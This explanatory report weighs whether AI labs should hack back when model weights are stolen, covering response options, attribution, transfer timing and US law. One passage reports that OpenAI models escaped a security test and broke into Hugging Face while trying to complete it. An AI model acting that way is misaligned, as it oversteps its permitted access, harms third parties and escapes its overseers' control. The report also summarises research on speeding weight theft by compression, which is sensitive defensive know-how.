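# Should companies hack back when their data or AI model weights are stolen?

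## What does it mean for a company to hack back?

Hacking back means responding to an intrusion by entering, disrupting or damaging a computer outside one's own network without its owner's permission. The target is usually a computer that the intruder seems to be using. The company may hope to stop a theft, destroy what the thief took, identify the thief or punish the thief. A private US company that does this on its own risks breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the country's main anti-hacking law. The idea still has supporters because victims often feel that they are on their own, a complaint that many opponents share. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a task force report from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, argues that the US government lacks the resources to defend every company online.

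The question became pressing in 2026, partly because of a presidential memorandum issued on 12 August. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders a programme in which vetted companies may hack foreign criminal groups under federal control. Then, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December that two leading AI developers were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of protection against model theft.

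Suppose an engineer at an AI lab notices that a machine inside the lab's network is sending out an unusual amount of data. The data is a one-terabyte file holding the weights of the lab's best model, and it is going to a server rented from a hosting company in another country. About 300 gigabytes have arrived, and the other 700 have yet to leave. The lab can see the server's internet address and use it to look up the hosting company, but it cannot see who is renting the server.

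Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and a thief with the weights gets many of its abilities without that expense, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains. The thief can also run the model without the safeguards that the developer puts around the commercial version. Exfiltration is the security term for copying data out of a network without authorisation. Unlike car theft, it leaves the victim with the original.

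The people on the lab's emergency call have several choices. They could cut the connection at once, or leave it up for a few minutes to learn how the intruder got in, losing more data in the meantime. They could call the hosting company or the FBI. One of the security staff has proposed the only option that amounts to hacking back. She has noticed that the rented server runs out-of-date software, and she thinks she could get inside it, look around and delete the 300 gigabytes.

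### The responses in order of reach

The lab's options, ordered by how far each one reaches beyond its own network, look like this.

1. Block at home. The lab closes the route that the file is taking and shuts off whatever account the intruder is using. Much of this work belongs before the theft. The developer of the Claude models, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so that data can leave only by routes that somebody has opened on purpose.

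2. Use decoys and beacons. A decoy is a false file or server that attracts an intruder and lets the defender watch. A beacon is a tracking signal placed in a file that reports where the file is opened. A related device, the dye packet, encrypts data automatically when an intruder takes it. The lab needs to have planted all of these beforehand.

3. Ask the hosting provider to act. The provider owns the rented server and can switch it off. If the provider refuses, a court may be able to force the matter. In 2020 Microsoft obtained a court order against the operators of Trickbot, a large malware network, and used it to disable the internet addresses of their control servers and make the contents inaccessible, as Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute think tank, recounts in an essay on the law of hacking back. Disabling an attacker's servers, domains or accounts through the courts,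 the police or the provider is known as a takedown.

4. Spy inside the attacker's server. The lab breaks in and looks, changing as little as it can. It might learn whether the 300 gigabytes have already moved on to another machine, or where the renter logs in from.

5. Delete the stolen copy there. The lab breaks in and erases the file, or encrypts it so that the thief cannot use it. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security calls attempts to get stolen data back "rescue missions" and adds a two-word verdict: "Rarely successful." One variant is "white-hat ransomware", which would lock the machine holding the stolen file and leave a notice telling the machine's owner to call the police.

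6. Damage the attacker's systems. The lab floods the server with traffic until it stops responding, or plants malware that ruins whatever the intruder keeps there. Getting rid of the file requires none of this. The purpose is to hurt the attacker.

At step 2, the company first touches a machine it does not own. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security describes two kinds of beacon. One alerts the owner when somebody tries to take the file out of its home network. The other travels with the file and sends back the internet addresses and network layout of the computers it passes through, so the victim's code is running on a stranger's computer. Aspen Digital considers the second kind probably impermissible for a private company, although it also sketches the defence that the thief carried the code there and the victim sent it no commands afterwards.

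Writers disagree about where active defence ends and hacking back begins. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), "active defense" covers the entire range, including retaliation. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security maintains that active defence and hacking back are not synonyms. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) classifies tracking beacons and decoy credentials as "passive hack back". It is more useful to reserve "active defence" for measures that go beyond blocking an intruder but stop short of breaking in, such as decoys and tracking signals, and "hacking back" for steps 4 to 6. A beacon that only reports where a file was opened is then at the outer edge of active defence, but it becomes hacking back if it also records keystrokes or searches the machine.

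Distance is a poor test of whether an action is hacking back. A request to a hosting company can affect the server that holds the stolen data, even in another country. This is not hacking back, because the hosting company owns the server and makes the change itself. The security engineer's plan might leave the same server in the same state, but it would be hacking back because she would lack the owner's permission.

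Deleting stolen files is also closer to sabotage than its defenders tend to suggest. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security distinguishes a rescue mission, meant to retrieve what the thief took, from a "hack back", meant to inflict damage. It advises against both. The White House's August memorandum instead classifies operations by what they do to the system. Secretly entering a system to collect information counts as surveillance, while destroying information on it counts as an "effects" operation, as does disabling the system. The White House's classification seems better for judging the lab's plan, because a server's owner who finds files missing can't know the intent of whoever deleted them.

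### Four aims that pull apart

A company responding to a theft may want to stop the transfer, delete the stolen copy, learn who took it, or punish the thief and deter future thefts. A single act can achieve less than it appears to. If the engineer breaks in and wipes the server, the transfer ends, but blocking the connection would have ended it too. Other copies may exist, and the loss may fall on the hosting company rather than on whoever rented the server.

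Stopping the transfer requires the least knowledge. The lab needs to know which of its machines is sending the file and over which connection, and it should be able to find both in its own logs. It doesn't need to know who is receiving the file. The natural response is to block the transfer from within the lab's own network and, if that fails, to ask the hosting provider to stop it. Breaking into the receiving server for this purpose makes sense only if the lab can no longer control its own outgoing connections, and a lab in that position is poorly equipped to attack someone else's systems.

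"Recovering" the file is a misleading phrase, because the lab never lost its own copy and wants to ensure that nobody else has one. This is at least conceivable for weights, because they are in a single file that a computer can erase. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the US policy institute RAND, contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's memories and cannot in general be isolated as one digital object. But to erase every stolen copy, the lab has to know every place the file has reached, and the address of one rented server is evidence of only one.

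Attribution means establishing which machine, person or organisation carried out an intrusion, and for whom. Each of these is usually harder to establish than the one before, and on the night of the theft the lab can identify only a machine. That machine is probably an intermediary, a hijacked or rented computer that belongs to someone else and that the attacker works through. Aspen Digital lists commercial cloud servers, hijacked routers in homes and small offices, and VPNs (services that hide a user's address) among the usual ways attackers hide. The security writer Bruce Schneier warns in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026) that a computer that looks like the source of an attack may be under the control of another computer, and its owner may be a victim too.

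Identifying the thief is easier if the lab waits, so this aim conflicts with the others. If the lab cuts the connection, the intruder learns that the lab has noticed. Wiping the server may destroy login records that could have led to a person. A lab that cares most about the thief's identity would rather have the hosting company preserve the disk and billing details than have anyone erase the disk.

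Punishment and deterrence need the strongest evidence. A lab that blocks the wrong address loses a little time and can reverse the block, but if it wrecks the wrong server, it harms someone who had no part in the theft. The lab has to know which person or organisation was responsible. For deterrence to work, the thief must also realise that the damage is a response to the theft rather than an unexplained disk failure. The case in favour, as Aspen Digital presents it, is that attackers who expect their servers to be wiped or the stolen data to be corrupted may decide that the theft is not worth the risk. Schneier regards such counterattacks as revenge, since they punish people whom no court has found guilty. Governments can punish and deter by other means, including indictments and sanctions, but these also require identifying the thief.

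### Who the thief might be

In the RAND study behind the five-level scale, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues worked out what it would take to protect weights from different attackers. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The summary lists 38 distinct attack methods and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Four kinds of thief matter for the lab.

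Criminal gangs want money, so they might threaten to publish the weights unless the lab pays, or look for a buyer. Current defences may well be enough to stop the gangs.

The thief could also be a state intelligence service. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, said that neither company was fully at level 3 and that their security was well below what defending against a state like China would require (quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Free Press Journal, 2026). The labs have begun recruiting to counter state espionage, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). If a state service is renting the server in the invented case, the engineer's plan would pit a private company against a foreign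 government.

Rival firms may be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing it to American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes millions of exchanges, many routed through resellers that hide the customer. After distillation, the victim doesn't even have the dubious option of hacking back to delete a stolen weights file, because the rival holds only a collection of answers and a new model of its own.

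Insiders already have some access, or know where to find it. In 2026 a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They took no weights. An insider who steals has an employer and a contract, so employment law may be more useful against them than hacking back.

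The lab cannot safely infer the type of thief from the quality of the break-in. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals, so a skilful intrusion is weaker evidence of a government than it used to be. The thief may not even be human. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its co-founder suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. He was right, but nobody had ordered the attack. Days later it emerged that OpenAI's models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face while trying to complete it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

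## Can a counterattack undo the theft of model weights?

A counterattack can undo a theft only by erasing every copy of the file, so its chance of success depends on where the file has been copied. While the weights are still being transferred, the lab can stop the theft by cutting the connection at its own end. Once a full copy is on the rented server, someone can still delete it, but the lab does not own the server. After the thief has copied the file to another machine or an offline disk, the lab can neither delete it nor check that it is gone.

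### While the file is leaving

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Transferring that much data takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. In the invented case, 700 gigabytes still has to be copied when the engineer notices the theft, so at the faster speed the lab has about 93 minutes before the transfer finishes.

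That is long enough to close a connection if the right people are awake and have the authority to do it. As a rough comparison, Anthropic took no more than 90 minutes to shut off the contractors after learning that they were using its models without permission, according to The Next Web. A lab that took 90 minutes in the invented case would stop the transfer after losing 975 of the 1,000 gigabytes. But the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

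If the lab cuts the connection at once, the thief keeps 30% of the file, which is probably worth little. A language model runs every piece of text through its layers in sequence, so a file with 70% missing will not work as the original does. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, also assume that part of a model is far less valuable to a thief than the whole. But the thief may come back for the rest. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that alters the stored weights at intervals, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They defeated it for a single layer of a small model, but recovering a whole model looked much harder. For the lab, finding and closing the intruder's way in matters more than deleting the stolen 300 gigabytes.

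The 93-minute estimate is also for a thief who sends the file at full size. Brown and colleagues report that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability. In their model of a slow, concealed theft, this cuts the time needed from months to days. Their starting point is weights stored at 16 bits, but the lab's file is already at 8 bits, so it could shrink by only about half that factor.

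| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Remaining 70% | 700 gigabytes | 93 minutes | 6.5 days |
| Whole file, compressed 16-fold from 16 bits | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| Whole file, compressed 100-fold from 16 bits | 20 gigabytes | under 3 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The lower rows should be read with some caution. The 16-fold figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, although the researchers did far less to restore it afterwards. The 100-fold end is more speculative still, because it rests partly on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter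 model matched the originals, and nobody ran that model through a full set of tests. However, larger models seemed easier to compress, so results from small ones may understate the problem for a leading lab.

A shorter transfer also gives the lab fewer chances to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a careful thief has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day. The lab would then catch a 180-day theft about one time in six and a six-day theft about one time in 170. Limits on outgoing traffic help because they lengthen the transfer again.

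### While the copy is on the rented server

If the alarm comes after the full terabyte has reached the rented server, cutting the connection is no longer enough. Deleting the data from the server could still undo the theft, provided the thief has not yet made another copy.

No public case shows how quickly thieves copy stolen weights onward, so any rate is a guess. If they do so at random, at a rate of 0.5 per hour, or once every two hours on average, the chance that the server still holds the only stolen copy after *t* hours is e^(−0.5*t*). This chance halves about every 83 minutes, falling to 61% after one hour, 37% after two, 14% after four and 2% after eight.

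The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 0.1 per hour, which might describe a careless criminal who leaves the file where it landed, the chance that the server still holds the only copy after four hours is 67%. At two per hour, it is about 0.03%. A thief who uses the server only as a relay could forward each piece as it arrives, so the server would never hold the only copy.

The 14% is an upper limit on the chance of success, because the security engineer must also have the right machine and her deletion must reach every copy that the machine's owner holds. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, again only for illustration, the chance of removing the last stolen copy after four hours falls to about 9%. The deletion could miss copies because a hosting company may keep automatic backups of its customers' disks, and someone who has broken into the rented machine may be unable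 to see them. The hosting company can find the backups and erase them or freeze them as evidence.

Inspecting the server before deleting anything would be of limited help. If the server's records show a large outgoing transfer, the engineer learns that she is too late. If they show no such transfer, she learns little, because the thief controls the machine and could have erased the records.

### After the copy has moved on

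A lab that wipes the stolen weights from one disk still can't be sure that no other copies exist. It can't search every computer that might hold them, and it can't hack into a drive that has been unplugged and put away. A thief who promised to delete everything could keep a copy without giving the lab any reason to suspect it.

The lab may still be able to recognise its model if it turns up elsewhere. Brown and colleagues hid a watermark in one layer of a model's weights to record when and in which data centre that copy had been in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second. They could still read the record without errors after training the model further, as a thief might, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests training a model to react to a secret passphrase, which the developer could type into any service suspected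 of running the stolen model.

Checking for the watermark requires a copy of the stolen file, while testing the passphrase only requires access to a service that runs the model. Neither helps if an intelligence agency uses the model in secret. Either could give a court evidence against a company that openly sells the stolen model, which would accomplish more than deleting one copy.

### Which thieves get this far

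Who steals the weights affects both how likely the theft is to succeed and how quickly the copy is moved elsewhere. The five-level scale in RAND (2024) matches each security level to a class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to withstand major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and level 4 the standard operations of the leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 is meant to withstand those agencies' top-priority operations, which could involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

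The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. For each attack method, they estimated how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. They then put each defence into the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for one or both of the two strongest. The experts agreed much less about what the two strongest classes can do, so the upper levels are less certain.

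In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. The leading labs still seem well short of that. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter, but Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, according to the Free Press Journal.

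This makes the plan to delete the file less likely to work. A thief who can beat level 3 is probably a state service or someone comparably skilled, with machines ready to receive the weights and no reason to leave them on a rented server. Deletion has the best odds against a slow or careless thief, whom the lab's existing defences should already keep out.

As of early December 2026, no hackers are publicly known to have broken into a leading lab and taken the weights of a closed model. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early-access customer, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

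Other intrusions, including the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models, did not reach the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Sella Nevo, who led the study, described one long intrusion in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Hackers linked to Russian foreign intelligence hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds and had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims. At the onward-copying rate assumed above, the chance that a server still holds the only copy is below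 one in 100,000 after one day.

### What the thief can do with the file

To run stolen weights, a thief also needs software, a description of the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and enough chips. RAND regards the first two as minor obstacles at most, since a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Getting enough chips is also manageable if the thief plans to serve only a few users. Storing one terabyte of weights takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes some more memory. RAND estimated that running a leading model in 2024 cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

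Serving millions of customers with a stolen model would be harder. Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to one, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Chinese companies are also short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, expects the shortage of Huawei's AI chips to last at least three more years, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Transformer adds that OpenAI planned to devote about eight times DeepSeek's entire computing power to a single project, an automated AI researcher.

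A thief may also have cheaper ways to get similar abilities. Some of the best Chinese models are free to download. Lawfare reports that one of them, Kimi 2.5, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with leading American models released only a month or two earlier, although it was weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws. Distillation is another way, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. Weights are therefore most worth stealing when the model is well ahead of anything freely available, and perhaps especially when the developer has not released it. Banerjee argues that an unreleased model that speeds up AI research could let a lagging country catch up quickly.

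Those are also the models whose theft could do the most harm to people outside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could ban and report their accounts because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. A thief running a stolen copy has no account to ban. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that further training can also remove the refusals built into a model, and that this danger doesn't fade when the developer releases a better model.

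Most of the people at risk would be neither customers nor shareholders of the lab, so a lab that thinks only about its own losses may spend too little on preventing a theft or wait too long to tell anyone about it. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic has called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together.

The security engineer's best argument also depends on high stakes. If the model could help somebody start an epidemic, even a 9% chance of erasing the last stolen copy looks valuable. But the hosting company would have a better chance of deleting the same file, since it can reach the backups, and it could first preserve records that might lead investigators to other copies. Her argument is therefore persuasive only if the hosting company refuses to act or can't be reached in time, and only during the few hours when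 there may still be a single copy to erase.

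## Does the law let a company hack back on its own?

US law almost certainly does not let a company hack back on its own. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, and it has no exception for a victim whose stolen data is on that computer. It is less certain how a court would treat a sympathetic victim. Stener (2026) notes in *Delegating Hacking Back* (Columbia Business Law Review) that the federal government has never prosecuted anyone for hacking back.

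### Entering a computer and damaging it

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes it a crime to intentionally access a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Lesser offences cover people who break in intentionally but cause damage recklessly or by accident.

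"Protected computer" covers practically any machine connected to the internet, including machines abroad if their use affects US commerce or communication. A server that has just received 300 gigabytes from an American lab would almost certainly qualify. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The definition does not depend on who owns the data, so erasing the lab's own stolen file seems to fit it. The lab could reasonably argue that a file's owner may authorise its destruction, but that doesn't help with the access offence, because permission to enter the server has to come from whoever controls it.

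The security engineer in the invented case would probably commit the access offence as soon as she got in and read a list of files. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison, or five years if she acted for commercial advantage, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that protecting a company's best model counts as commercial advantage.

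Deleting the file would expose her to up to ten years in prison if the deletion caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Physical injury, a threat to public health or damage to ten or more computers would also be enough. Loss includes the cost of investigating the incident and restoring the system. If the hosting company paid an outside investigator $250 an hour, 20 hours of work would reach the threshold. The CFAA also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so she could face charges even if the deletion failed, and so could colleagues on the emergency call who approved the plan.

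Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue within two years, normally only if the loss reaches the same $5,000. The law doesn't bar the thief from suing, but a thief would have to appear in court, so a likelier plaintiff is the hosting company or another customer whose data was on the same machine. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, point out that a company could still be sued even if the government chooses not to prosecute. They add that most US states, including New York, California and Virginia, have their own hacking laws, which an informal promise from federal officials would not cover.

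A good motive is unlikely to protect a company that hacks back. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the CFAA when he used a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was improper. Aspen Digital suggests that, by the same reasoning, a victim's constructive purpose may be irrelevant when the access was not permitted. In 2015, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents*, the Justice Department advised victims of intrusions not to access, damage or impair a system that seemed to be involved in the attack, because doing so is likely illegal "regardless of motive".

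### Self-defence, property and necessity

Even without a written exception, a company might have a defence, because American courts recognise some defences that Congress did not write into the statute. Someone who punches an attacker can plead self-defence even if the assault law doesn't mention it.

Self-defence is a poor fit for data theft. It normally excuses force against a person who is about to cause bodily harm, while a company that hacks back acts against a machine to protect a file. The machine also probably belongs to a hosting company that hasn't threatened anyone.

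Defence of property comes closer to justifying hacking back. Under the common law, victims of physical theft may take limited, non-violent steps to get their goods back. Aspen Digital describes a 2016 Hoover Institution paper in which Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin argue that this tradition could justify reading the CFAA narrowly, or even give victims a separate legal basis for hacking back. Others cite the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

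Lenity might help a company whose beacon reported an address from a stranger's computer, since it is debatable whether the company "accessed" anything. It would help much less if someone exploited a security flaw to break into a server, which is clearly unauthorised access. A weakness of the property argument is that the old rules are about recovering goods, and the lab still has its file.

If the stolen model could help someone cause an epidemic, the lab's most promising defence is necessity, the claim that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. But in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court left open whether federal courts may recognise this defence when a statute doesn't provide for it. And in *United States v. Bailey* (1980), it held that the defence fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative. Since the lab can cut its own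 connection or ask the hosting company for help, it could argue necessity only if the hosting company refused or didn't answer. Even then, the lab would have to show that it reasonably expected the deletion to prevent the harm, which would be hard if, as in the earlier illustration, the deletion had about a 9% chance of removing the last stolen copy.

According to Stener, no federal criminal court has heard a prosecution for hacking back, so none has had the chance to accept any of these defences. Aspen Digital cites no civil ruling that adopts the property argument. Members of Congress tried and failed to add a defence for victims to the CFAA in 2017 and 2019, which suggests that they did not think existing law provided one.

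### What counts as a defensive measure

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mainly encourages companies to share information about threats, but it also explicitly allows a company to monitor its own systems and "operate a defensive measure" on them, even where other laws would prohibit it. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows the company to do the same on another organisation's system only with that organisation's written consent.

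A defensive measure can be any action, device or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. But the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) exclude anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not consented. The engineer's plan is excluded because it involves unauthorised access, even before she deletes anything.

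The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recognised a right of self-defence when it reported on the bill that became the Act, but it evidently meant defence within a company's own network. Its report, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), refers to organisations' "inherent right of self-defense" to protect their networks and data. The same paragraph rules out "offensive" measures, such as entering another organisation's system or running code on it without permission. A measure on a company's own network could still qualify as defensive if it had minor effects elsewhere, even foreseeable ones, as long as it caused no substantial harm. But the committee also stated that the bill's protection from lawsuits did not extend to defensive measures, so a company that misjudged those effects could still face a claim.

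Consent offers the lab a better route than self-defence. If the hosting company had the right to let the engineer into the server and did so, her access would be authorised. The 2015 Act is of limited use here, because a measure on a consenting organisation's system must protect that organisation's own rights or property. The lab would therefore rely mainly on the CFAA's requirement that access be "without authorization". It would also want the permission in writing, and to know whether it covered deletion as well as entry.

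The 2015 Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. It first lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. Congress then renewed it through September, and later extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending law. Industry groups want a long renewal, but Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held one up over free speech concerns.

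The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate's version had stalled. Another short extension may come first. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that on 5 December Representative Joe Courtney predicted negotiators would extend stopgap funding into March. It is not certain that the deal would include the 2015 Act.

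If the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed, the law on hacking back would not change, because the Act has never permitted it, but ordinary defence could weaken. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that companies may share less about threats without the Act's legal protections, and that the market for providing security services to other companies may collapse without its explicit permissions.

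### Which tactics are lawful?

The table shows how these federal rules apply to a private company acting without a court order, government direction or the server owner's consent. State law may be stricter.

| Tactic | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys on the company's own network | Lawful | The intruder comes to the decoy, and the company touches nobody else's machine. |
| Files that encrypt themselves | Lawful if they do so on the company's own systems; disputed if they run code elsewhere | A company may scramble its own data at home. Code that runs on a stranger's computer may count as access. |
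| Beacon that reports only its location | Disputed | The company planted it at home, but it runs and sends data from someone else's computer. |
| Beacon that also records keystrokes or screens | Probably unlawful | It collects information from inside a computer that the company has no permission to search. |
| Watching the thief's server from outside | Lawful for public information; disputed for probing | Anyone may look at what a server shows the public. Testing it for weaknesses comes closer to access. |
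| Entering the server to look around | Unlawful | This is the access offence, even if nothing on the server changes. |
| Deleting the stolen file there | Unlawful | The company has entered without permission and made data unavailable. |
| Knocking the server offline | Unlawful | Loss of availability counts as damage, and the offence does not require a break-in. |

Aspen Digital is slightly more cautious about the worst cases, flooding a server and planting malware, which it rates "likely impermissible" rather than flatly illegal. It leaves room for creative legal arguments about the malware, though they seem weakest when a person knowingly breaks into a particular machine, as the engineer would.

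The difficult cases are tools, such as beacons, that a company sets up on its own systems but that later run on someone else's computer. Cooper and colleagues note that supporters of beacons might argue that the thief consented to the tracking by taking the file. That argument is reasonable if the thief opens the file on their own laptop. It is much weaker if the file is on a hijacked computer, because that computer's owner didn't take the file or agree to be tracked.

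John Carlin, a lawyer who wrote the Aspen Digital essay, said in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* (2026) that beacons are in a "grayer area". He thought a beacon that causes damage looks more like traditional hacking back, and that the legal question is how to classify one that only signals its location. His essay is stricter, but it groups beacons with keyloggers and screen-grabbing tools. The legal case for a beacon that sends back one internet address is stronger than that grouping implies.

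Self-encrypting files raise a similar problem. Aspen Digital considers them permissible, assuming they affect only the company's own systems and data. A lab can meet that condition by keeping the weights encrypted and storing the key elsewhere. The thief then gets an unreadable file, and no code has to run on the thief's machine. A file carrying a program that encrypts other data on the receiving computer is closer to the "booby traps" that Aspen Digital rates likely impermissible.

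Examining a server from outside can also carry legal risk. The engineer may have noticed the out-of-date software because many servers announce their software version to anyone who connects. Systematically testing every entry point is riskier because, as Aspen Digital notes, courts have interpreted "access" very broadly. Port scanning means probing a system to find its open connection points. Stener mentions it among the tools that Congress could explicitly legalise, which suggests that its legality is not already clear.

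There is much less doubt that decoys are lawful. In *Is the Cyber Posse a good idea?* (2026), DePeppe, a former legal adviser to the US Army's cyber commands, counts decoys and "attribution traps" on a company's own network among the lawful options. DePeppe reasons that deceiving an intruder is not unauthorised access.

### Can a company borrow the government's authority?

Subsection (f) of the CFAA exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a US intelligence agency. It does not mention companies. People have argued since at least 2013 about whether an agency can have a company do the work, and whether the exception then protects the company.

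Stener argues that the exception already allows this, so Congress would not have to amend the CFAA. Stener proposes a regulated industry of "hack-back contractors" with security clearances. They would act for victims under orders from an agency such as the FBI, which would approve each operation beforehand and review it afterwards. Stener cites as precedent the country's long use of private military contractors and, before them, privateers, the private ships that Congress licensed to attack enemy vessels in the War of 1812.

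The legal case for delegation relies on two recent lawsuits, neither of which involved a company hacking back. In *Naicom v. DISH*, a Puerto Rican broadcaster accused DISH Network, its related company NagraStar and federal officials of using a piracy investigation as a pretext to steal its technology. The broadcaster claimed that the defendants had accessed its computers without authorisation during searches for which the officials had obtained warrants. In March 2024 a federal district court dismissed the CFAA claim, finding that the warrants authorised the companies' investigative activity. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in December 2025.

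*Naicom* supports the view that the exception can protect a private company working alongside the police. But a judge had issued warrants for the searches in that case, which took place at the broadcaster's premises in US territory. A contractor breaking into a foreign server might have no warrant and no officer present, and might be less sure whose machine it was entering. The appeals court also refused a request for an opinion explaining its decision, so other courts have little of its reasoning to follow.

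The second lawsuit is weaker support. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, for using WhatsApp's systems to deliver spyware to about 1,400 devices. NSO invoked the law enforcement exception, and WhatsApp asked the court to strike out that defence. In August 2024 the court thought it premature to rule out certain defences, but it rejected this one because NSO had not made even an initial showing that the exception applied. Stener reads the order as leaving the defence available to a company with better evidence. That reading is fair, but the court only declined to rule the argument out and did not accept it. NSO later lost the case and has appealed.

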